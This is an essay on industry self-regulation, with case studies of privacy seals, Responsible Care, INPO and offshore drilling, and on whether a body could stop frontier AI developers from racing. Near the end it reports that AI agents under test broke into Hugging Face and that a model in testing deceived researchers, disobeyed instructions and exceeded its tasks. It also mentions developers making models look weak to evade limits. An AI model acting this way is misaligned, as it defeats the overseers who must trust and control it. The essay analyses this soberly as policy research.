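Economists call this problem adverse selection. An insurer that charges everyone the same price will attract the people who expect to claim most. Similarly, if a badge of honesty is cheap and nobody checks applicants carefully, a dishonest shop has more reason to apply than a famous, honest one, which has little to gain from it.

Edelman put the condition for a useful badge in terms of probability. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it has the seal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a site with the seal is trustworthy is

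P(*t* | *s*) = P(*s* | *t*) × P(*t*) / P(*s*).

A site with the seal is more likely to be trustworthy than sites in general only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew these figures and saw the seal should have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

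If shoppers had all known this, the seal would have become worthless and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman thinks it survived because people learn slowly, so the early members' reputation helped to sell the seal to later ones. By SiteAdvisor's measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy. By January 2006, 1,554 sites were certified, including less popular ones, and 3.4% were untrustworthy. But SiteAdvisor had no records from 1998, so Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

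Adverse selection also affected Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to join if they polluted more than similar firms or worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. But large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, and they had reputations to protect, so some members wanted the programme to succeed. How firms behave after joining is a separate problem, which economists call moral hazard, and even an SRO that screened its applicants perfectly would still have to monitor them for it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger designed their method to remove the effect of who joined, so their 15.9% figure is an estimate of how membership changed behaviour.

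Stricter screening seemed to make a rival seal, BBBOnLine, more reliable. Sites had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the advantage could be due to chance. The process was slow, and a backlog built up. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 certificates when it closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had taken part.

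### The government case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member each year, but the FTC (2015) alleged that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but, according to the FTC, kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies described it as a non-profit, in wording TRUSTe had originally supplied. The settlement required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, stop misrepresenting its checks, and report in more detail on a scheme it ran under the children's online privacy law.

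The FTC was able to bring the case under a law against deception because TRUSTe had promised yearly checks and had not carried them out. It would have been much harder for the FTC to act against a certifier that had weak standards but described them honestly.

Four years later, Worley cited TRUSTe as a successful SRO in his proposal for AGI, arguing that it had largely kept governments outside the European Union from regulating online privacy. His source was a 1999 article, written before anyone had tested the seal. He may be right about its effect on governments. The FTC endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, and Edelman writes that TRUSTe's founding companies had wanted this. But that was a success for the industry, while the public got a seal that was more common on bad sites than on good ones. An AI body that succeeded in the same way would hold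 off legislation while its members kept racing.

### When voluntary schemes do help

King later set out the conditions for success in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. The first is a direct way of punishing members, followed by impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Competition law may stop an association from imposing penalties itself, so the more effective schemes rely on the power of government or campaigning organisations. A federal regulator backed INPO, the US nuclear operators' body, and King and Lenox suggest that this is why it did better than Responsible Care.

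Outside audits have a mixed record. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, reduced their emissions more than other plants did. The chemical association modelled Responsible Care's certification on the same standard, with no detectable effect. The difference may be that plants chose ISO 14001, sometimes because their customers wanted it, while the association imposed certification on all its members, including reluctant ones.

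Public results make it possible to check whether a scheme works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner belonged to the programme, and they doubted that the same test would be possible in most industries. They also suggested that public attention may have shifted to firms outside the programme, which would explain why those firms improved faster. For privacy seals, Edelman proposed that regulators publish complaints about certified sites and that careless certifiers be liable for their worst mistakes.

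The best evidence on legal pressure comes from Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had promised the government that they would police themselves. They were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Regular inspection seems to work better than a single warning, which may be a problem for the 2026 AI plan, given the White House's warning to the three companies. Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely than others to follow through.

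## Why did the nuclear operators' body succeed, and can its model be copied?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, like Responsible Care, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and lets its inspectors in. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

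### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread the problem and made it worse, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor. The operators there had caught the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

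A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter federal rules. Utilities founded INPO that December. Its first president, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff also came from the nuclear navy.

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, is the standard history of INPO. Industry officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they saw that an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could close all the others. Rees calls their system communitarian regulation, in which members hold one another to shared professional standards, largely through peer pressure.

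### Inspections, grades and premiums

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, and its *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked at the time. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries, which a government agency usually can't do. Its board consisted mainly of utility chief executives, so the industry controlled it.

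INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and another two on site, watching how people worked and testing operators in a simulator. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim only for compliance. It posted useful lessons on a members-only website, without naming the plant.

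Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other utilities might then lend the poorly performing plant some of their staff.

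Grades also affected the price of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and losses from long shutdowns. Its staff could visit INPO's office to read the grades, and it charged less to insure the sites with the best ones. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its cover unless it could show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none had ever tried to do.

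### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early test was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the utility's board. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found performance declining at the plant in December 1984. They returned a year later and gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but found him and his managers defensive. In October 1986 INPO improved the plant's grade to a 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on shift.

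The Oil Spill Commission says INPO's concerns prompted that order, but Pate himself traced it to six General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make the control room more professional. When its managers failed to act on what the engineers told them, the engineers went to the NRC. The commission also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after it first received that grade.

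INPO was more forceful once the plant had closed. In August 1987 Pate warned the board committee that the utility's recovery plan would not bring lasting change, and in September his inspectors gave the plant another 5. That December the utility refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and the utility gave way. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview documents, including a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

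In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He objected that the utility had punished people at the plant but nobody at headquarters. He also asked the utility to send the letter to the plant's co-owners, NEIL and senior NRC officials, all of whom could hurt it in ways that INPO could not.

Austin told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 29 January that the company believed the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, and other executives also lost their jobs. The NRC later imposed its largest fine yet on a utility and, for the first time, fined individual operators.

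The case made INPO's reputation and shows that the body would confront a member. But the confrontation took three years to succeed, and by then the NRC had closed the plant and the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million.

### How much safer did plants become?

The NRC counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and 52 in 2007, although slightly more reactors were running by then. Over about the same period, the average number of "significant events" (the NRC's term for the more serious safety problems) per reactor fell almost to zero. The Oil Spill Commission reports a sixfold drop in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s.

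It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Researchers could test Responsible Care by comparing its members with other chemical firms, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there was no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, including those on operator training and emergency planning, and operators were gaining experience every year. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to isolate INPO's contribution with a model. According to Camacho, they found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Such a model depends on its assumptions about what plants would have done without INPO.

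Market reform is another possible cause. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), linked the sales and the mergers that followed to a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and improved on some measures. But unplanned shutdowns had fallen a long way before the sales began, so reform can't explain most of the improvement.

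INPO is fairly modest about its role. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that the teams at the utilities "deserve the bulk of the credit". INPO also missed the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

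INPO probably made plants safer, since it spread the kind of lesson that had not reached Three Mile Island. Rees's evidence is mainly historical, drawn from how people in the industry behaved and explained themselves, and nobody has reliably measured the effect.

### Why utilities put up with it

The utilities had good reason to fear one another's mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the American industry hardly expanded for three decades. The utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of every reactor to contribute if an accident at any American plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made utilities notice it.

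Nuclear operators also had little to lose by helping each other. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies whose prices the state set, so a Pennsylvania utility could show its control room to an engineer from Illinois without losing customers. INPO survived when competition came later, which suggests that complete monopoly was not essential. But even in a competitive market, a nuclear plant makes money by running steadily, and a neighbour that learns to do the same does it little harm.

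Following INPO's advice usually paid for itself, too. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many of the measures that prevent accidents also prevent shutdowns, so a utility that followed INPO's recommendations could expect to sell more electricity.

INPO had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignored INPO risked NRC intervention. It also risked an insurance penalty, which did not depend on the government. But *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the industry had both a regulator and insurers before 1979, and neither prevented Three Mile Island. The change after the accident was that utilities began to inspect each other.

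New reactor companies may not feel the same pressure. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Others were considering it, and many were years from generating power. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers tended to see INPO as red tape because they had not yet seen its benefits. The NRC planned to cut its own inspections, partly because, it said, the industry's safety culture was so strong. If the newcomers stay out of INPO, the NRC will be relying on a body that doesn't cover them.

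### The copy in offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the worst offshore oil spill in US history. The Oil Spill Commission blamed BP, its contractors and an industry that had written too many of its own rules. The American Petroleum Institute (API) was both the main author of the industry's safety standards and its chief lobbyist. The government had turned many of those standards into regulations. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. API had also resisted for years a federal rule that would have required each company to have a complete safety management system.

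The commission recommended an industry safety institute modelled on INPO to supplement a stronger government regulator. The institute would have its own auditors, helped by experts on loan from member companies, and companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government could make membership a condition of drilling in federal waters. Above all, the commission thought the institute had to be separate from API.

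It also explained why copying INPO would be difficult. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use few designs, while drilling rigs move between sites and their technology keeps changing. The oil industry is also more fragmented, and its companies feared that inspectors would reveal their trade secrets to competitors and that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims.

Within months, API announced its own version, the Center for Offshore Safety. McIntyre (2011), in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*, quoted API's assurance that its "separately funded standards and certification arm" would run the programme, which separated the Center from API's lobbyists but kept it within API.

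Five years later, the Center had recruited only a small part of the industry. In May 2016 its members were 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment companies, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. The Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) counts about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf of Mexico at the time. The National Academies committee wanted the Center to leave API and membership to become compulsory. Charlie Williams, the Center's director, replied in the Oil & Gas Journal that he would love everyone to join, but that non-members could already use its tools (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

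Neither change had happened by the time of the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), though that report viewed the Center more favourably. It noted that sharing API's administration left the Center more money for safety work, and that the Center had cut its fees, which brought in smaller companies. The Center had also set up a system for accrediting the independent auditors that federal rules now required, and its members produced about 60% of the oil and gas from federal waters. The same committee's main report, *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), judged that the industry had become considerably better at managing the risk of a disaster, and gave much of the credit to new federal rules. It also found no visible industry-wide commitment to a safety culture, and too little data to measure a trend.

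Bud Danenberger, a former federal offshore regulator who sat on the 2016 committee, has since shown on his website, Bud's Offshore Energy, that the Center's own data are incomplete. He accepts that members accounted for 78% of activity in 2024. But he compared the Center's figures with the government's and found that the Center had counted only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths in federal waters from 2020 to 2024. Five of the uncounted deaths occurred in 2022 at facilities whose operators were not members.

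The Center does useful work, but it leaves out most of what made INPO uncomfortable for its members. It accredits auditors instead of sending in its own teams, and a company can drill without joining. The oil industry had suffered a disaster comparable to Three Mile Island, so a shared disaster was evidently not enough to produce another INPO.

### Would the conditions hold for frontier developers?

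A serious AI accident might well hurt every frontier developer. Few voters or legislators know much about how one company's models differ from another's, so a disaster caused by one company could bring restrictions on all of them. This is the strongest parallel with nuclear power, but it has two weaknesses. First, a smaller failure may benefit rivals, because customers may switch to them. Second, the utilities learned that they depended on each other's safety from an accident that released little radiation. Thomas argues that AI regulation has to prevent harms that may be irreversible, so developers can't count on a first accident that is mild enough to learn from.

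AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, which can license a plant, inspect it and shut it down for poor management. Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency for AI. Developers also don't need a mutual insurer's approval to train a model, so there is no ready counterpart to NEIL's premiums.

The biggest difference is competition. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that it dropped a safety commitment partly because "competitors are blazing ahead". INPO's inspectors include employees of other utilities, which would be awkward in AI because engineers from Google and Anthropic would be examining how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Developers might still agree to share reports of accidents and near misses with the names removed, as INPO's members do. Even rivals would gain from this, because warning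 others about a dangerous failure reveals much less than showing them a training method.

INPO offers no precedent for an agreement among AI developers to slow down. Its members mostly found that safer plants ran for more of the year, and it has never had to ask a utility to generate less electricity so that the others could feel safe.

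## Why would AI developers race, and what would a body have to change?

Worley tried to work out what would persuade AI developers to hold back, and saw several reasons to set up an SRO for AGI. It could certify developers' safety work and coordinate efforts that would otherwise compete. It would not belong to any one company, university or country. It could also direct money to safety research and make that research more respectable among the people building the systems. It would let experts in AGI safety manage the industry, rather than leaving it to people who might know less about safety or worry less about human extinction.

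Worley also worried that the body might become a guild that kept out qualified researchers, or draw money and effort away from technical work on safety. It might reward the wrong things and make AGI less safe, or give the impression that more was being done than was the case, as TRUSTe did for online privacy. He concluded that an SRO would do more good than harm if it was well managed, concentrated on safety and kept up with research. Those conditions are demanding, and the ten organisations he suggested for the job, such as the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute, were mostly research institutes and charities that could do little more than try to persuade developers.

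### A $4 trillion prize

Worley imagines two companies that must each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, which has a market worth $4 trillion. If one company develops it first, that company takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses the $1 trillion it spent. If they finish together, they split the market and each makes a $1 trillion profit.

A company with an even chance of winning would make $1 trillion on average, the same as from a tie. Worley therefore thinks it should be easy to persuade both companies to aim for a tie and concentrate on safety. But either could then pretend to cooperate and race in secret. The table shows the profits in trillions of dollars, with A's first.

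| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A makes 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. If B races, A makes 1 by racing and loses 1 by holding back. Racing is worth 2 more in both cases, so A should race whatever it expects B to do. This makes racing a dominant strategy for A, and the same reasoning applies to B.

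To make holding back the better choice, a body has to reduce the payoff from racing by more than $2 trillion. With a penalty of $2.1 trillion, a company whose rival holds back makes $0.9 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by holding back too. If its rival races, it loses $1.1 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by holding back.

Worley suggests five instruments:

- inspections that show each company that the other is cooperating
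- financial penalties written into a contract
- social sanctions, through publicity
- sharing discoveries between companies
- shutting down any AGI that a company built outside the agreement.

Penalties and bad publicity reduce what a company earns by racing, and a shutdown removes the reward for winning. Sharing discoveries makes it harder to get far ahead, although a company racing in secret would be unlikely to share the important ones. Inspections are needed to find out whom to punish, but they don't change the profits themselves.

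Worley thought a body would probably need several of these at once, so that the total stayed above $2 trillion even if one failed. Governments would have to enforce some of them, and armed forces might be racing too. He therefore wanted companies and universities to have an SRO that worked with an intergovernmental organisation able to influence states, such as the United Nations.

### When a company can cheat unnoticed

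In Worley's calculation, every company that races incurs the penalty. The calculations below, which are not in his paper, relax his assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the body catches a racer with probability *q*. Racing still brings in an extra $2 trillion, but the company now pays the penalty, *P*, only some of the time. Holding back is the better choice only if

*q* × *P* > 2, or *P* > 2/*q*.

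The penalty must exceed $4 trillion if the body catches half of all racers, and $10 trillion if it catches one in five. A company that won outright would take only $4 trillion in revenue, so it could not pay either penalty from that revenue. If the body can take no more than the winner's $3 trillion profit, it has to catch more than two-thirds of racers.

False accusations make this harder, because a company that holds back may still be punished. If inspectors catch half of the racers but also accuse one innocent company in ten, the necessary penalty rises from $4 trillion to $5 trillion.

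The threat of shutdown can deter a company regardless of how much it can pay. A company that wins the race but has to switch off its AGI before selling anything loses $4 trillion in revenue. That threat is enough to deter a company whose rival is holding back, provided the chance of detection is above 50%. But the body must find the system before the company starts selling and have the legal power to turn it off.

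Customers might impose part of the penalty. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race as a series of rounds. A team that ignores safety may be found out, and it then earns nothing because customers will not adopt its product. Developers now sell a succession of models, so this is closer to their situation than Worley's single prize. But losing one round's income may not deter a company that expects its next model to win the whole market.

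The prize for coming first matters as much as the chance of detection. If the winner took three-quarters of the market instead of all of it, racing would be worth only $1 trillion more than holding back, and the necessary penalty would halve. Several developers now sell competing models, so the market is not yet winner-takes-all. AGI might change that if the first company to build it could use it to stay ahead.

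Companies could also agree to a windfall clause, promising in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this idea with a race model. Under such a clause, the body would need to find out which companies had made enormous profits, which is much easier than finding out which had broken the rules.

### What the companies would gain from an agreement

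The two companies in Worley's game each make $1 trillion whether they both race or both hold back. Their combined profit is always $2 trillion, because together they always spend $2 trillion to win a market worth $4 trillion. So they gain nothing as a pair by holding back, and have no reason to pay even a small fee for a body that would make them do it. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, paid for INPO because an accident at one plant could hurt them all.

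Worley puts the effect on everyone else in a separate table, where humanity's payoff is plus infinity if both companies cooperate and minus infinity if either races. These payoffs convey the stakes, but they rule out ordinary expected-value calculations. Suppose a policy raised the chance that both companies would cooperate from 10% to 90%. The expected value before and after the change would be an infinite gain plus an infinite loss, which is undefined, so we couldn't use it to show that the policy had helped.

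A finite loss is easier to work with. Let *d* be the amount, in trillions of dollars, that each company expects to lose if anyone races. The loss might come from an accident that leads governments to shut down the whole industry, for example. The profits then become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1 − *d*, 3 − *d* |
| **A races** | 3 − *d*, −1 − *d* | 1 − *d*, 1 − *d* |

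If *d* is between 0 and 2, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, they end up worse off than if neither had. When *d* is 1, for instance, they make nothing if both race and $1 trillion each if both hold back. They now have a reason to want a body that can bind them both.

The penalty can also be smaller, since a company that breaks the agreement brings the loss on itself. When *d* is 1.5 and the body catches one racer in five, a penalty of just over $2.5 trillion is enough to stop a company from racing while its rival keeps the agreement. But a company that expects its rival to race expects to suffer the loss anyway, so deterring it would still take a penalty of more than $10 trillion.

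Once *d* is above 2, a company no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint is stable without any penalty. Mutual racing is also stable, since a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too. This is an assurance game, in which each company will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. In this version, it has to believe that the chance of its rival holding back is greater than 2/*d*, which is 67% if *d* is 3, 50% if it is 4, and 20% if it is 10. The body's task is then to reassure each company that the other will hold back, and good inspections are more useful for this than heavy fines.

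*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance when both face the same risk of disaster. It finds that the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. The assurance game gives less reason for hope, because two companies can both be terrified of a disaster and still race if neither trusts the other.

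Nobody knows how large *d* is for a real developer, and rivals may disagree about it. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated will race even if its competitor is willing to stop. Shareholders also can't lose more than they have invested, however much damage a disaster does to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats this harm to others, which developers don't have to pay for, as a separate problem from the competition between firms. Even a developer with no rivals might therefore move too fast, and a body that only ended the race would not fix that.

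### More rivals, and better-informed ones

Companies in Worley's model can only race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams, *n*, each of which chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Each team also has a level of ability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

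Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, the race depends mainly on ability, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. If every team's ability is public, the most able team wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. The smaller its lead, the more risk it takes. If each team knows only its own ability, the weaker teams take the most risk.

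The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. The percentages illustrate how the model behaves and would change with different values of *μ* or *e*.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
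| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity, *e*, to 0.5 lowers the risk with two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. Adding teams can even reduce the risk when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. The link between weakness and recklessness is also the main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

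Under this model, two of Worley's instruments could do harm. Sharing discoveries could shrink the leader's advantage and make the leader less careful, although Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing as a way to build trust. Inspections could be harmful if they revealed to each company how capable its rivals' AI systems were, so a body might do better to report only whether each member was keeping the agreement.

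But the teams in the table have no agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make one harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI advances. It may be best for inspectors to know a great deal and competitors very little.

More rivals also make reassurance harder. A company that is 90% sure that each of four rivals will hold back is only 66% sure that all four will, if they decide independently. To reduce the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues mainly suggest encouraging mergers, which would raise problems under competition law.

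### Do real developers race?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and that one of them called the new schedule "reckless". Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, and both articles rely on the same Financial Times report.

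OpenAI's own policy is more direct evidence. That month the company revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). By announcing this, OpenAI told its rivals that its caution depends partly on theirs.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that promise with a list of measures it would take alone and a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the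 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw this as abandoning hard commitments for arguments that Anthropic considered reasonable.

Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement of the change (Anthropic, 2026) cited tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. The policy says that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore retreated partly because it expected to be left behind, before any rival had taken advantage of a pause.

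Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises restraint in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This is much like the careful leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary, as a company would in an assurance game. The policy also leaves it free to pause in other cases. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and a body with inspectors might be able to provide that information.

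OpenAI has since slowed down on its own, which neither company in a prisoner's dilemma would do. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power for the work it covered, which gives some idea of how much a less careful rival could save.

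Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore paused without any promise that its closest competitor would too. It may also have had private reasons. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. But the delay was short, and the large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

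A month later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

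This was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But several things made it easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. Customers don't want an agent that disobeys them, so safety and profit favoured the same decision. OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a developer will accept some delay when its own tests give alarming results. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would let a rival overtake it to protect the public.

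People in the industry believe the pressure is real. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a similar argument for shared safety standards. These views are informed, but they are also convenient for the companies, because it is hard to blame a developer for going fast if it cannot slow down alone.

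Thomas thinks compulsory membership would remove the pressure, because no company would lose by investing in safety if all of them had to meet the same standard. That depends on whether the body can see who is meeting it. Everyone can see when a developer releases a model, so a rule requiring a minimum period of testing before release would be fairly easy to enforce. A limit on training would be much harder to enforce, because companies train their models where rivals can't see. If inspectors caught only one breach in five, Worley's companies would still be better off racing under compulsory membership unless the penalty exceeded $10 trillion.

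## How could a body tell whether its members are holding back?

Existing SROs inspect what their members do and the records they keep. FINRA uses computers to check trades, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority scans advertisements, and INPO's teams watch operators at work. To enforce an agreement on pacing, a body would also have to know how capable each member's best model is and how quickly the next one is improving.

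New releases are a poor guide to whether a developer is holding back, because it can use a model internally for months, letting it write code and run experiments for its successor, and never sell it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful dates for an outside evaluator is the day a model became available to most of the company's own staff. Public test scores show what a model can do, but Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that only evidence from inside the companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

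Companies normally want their models to look strong, but a limit would give a developer close to it a reason to cheat by making its model look weak. A measure is therefore of little use to a body if a company can easily worsen its model's result without making the model less capable.

### Counting computing power

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. In September 2026, Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so a body could make the kind of independent check that Madoff's examiners never made, by comparing a member's records with those of its suppliers.

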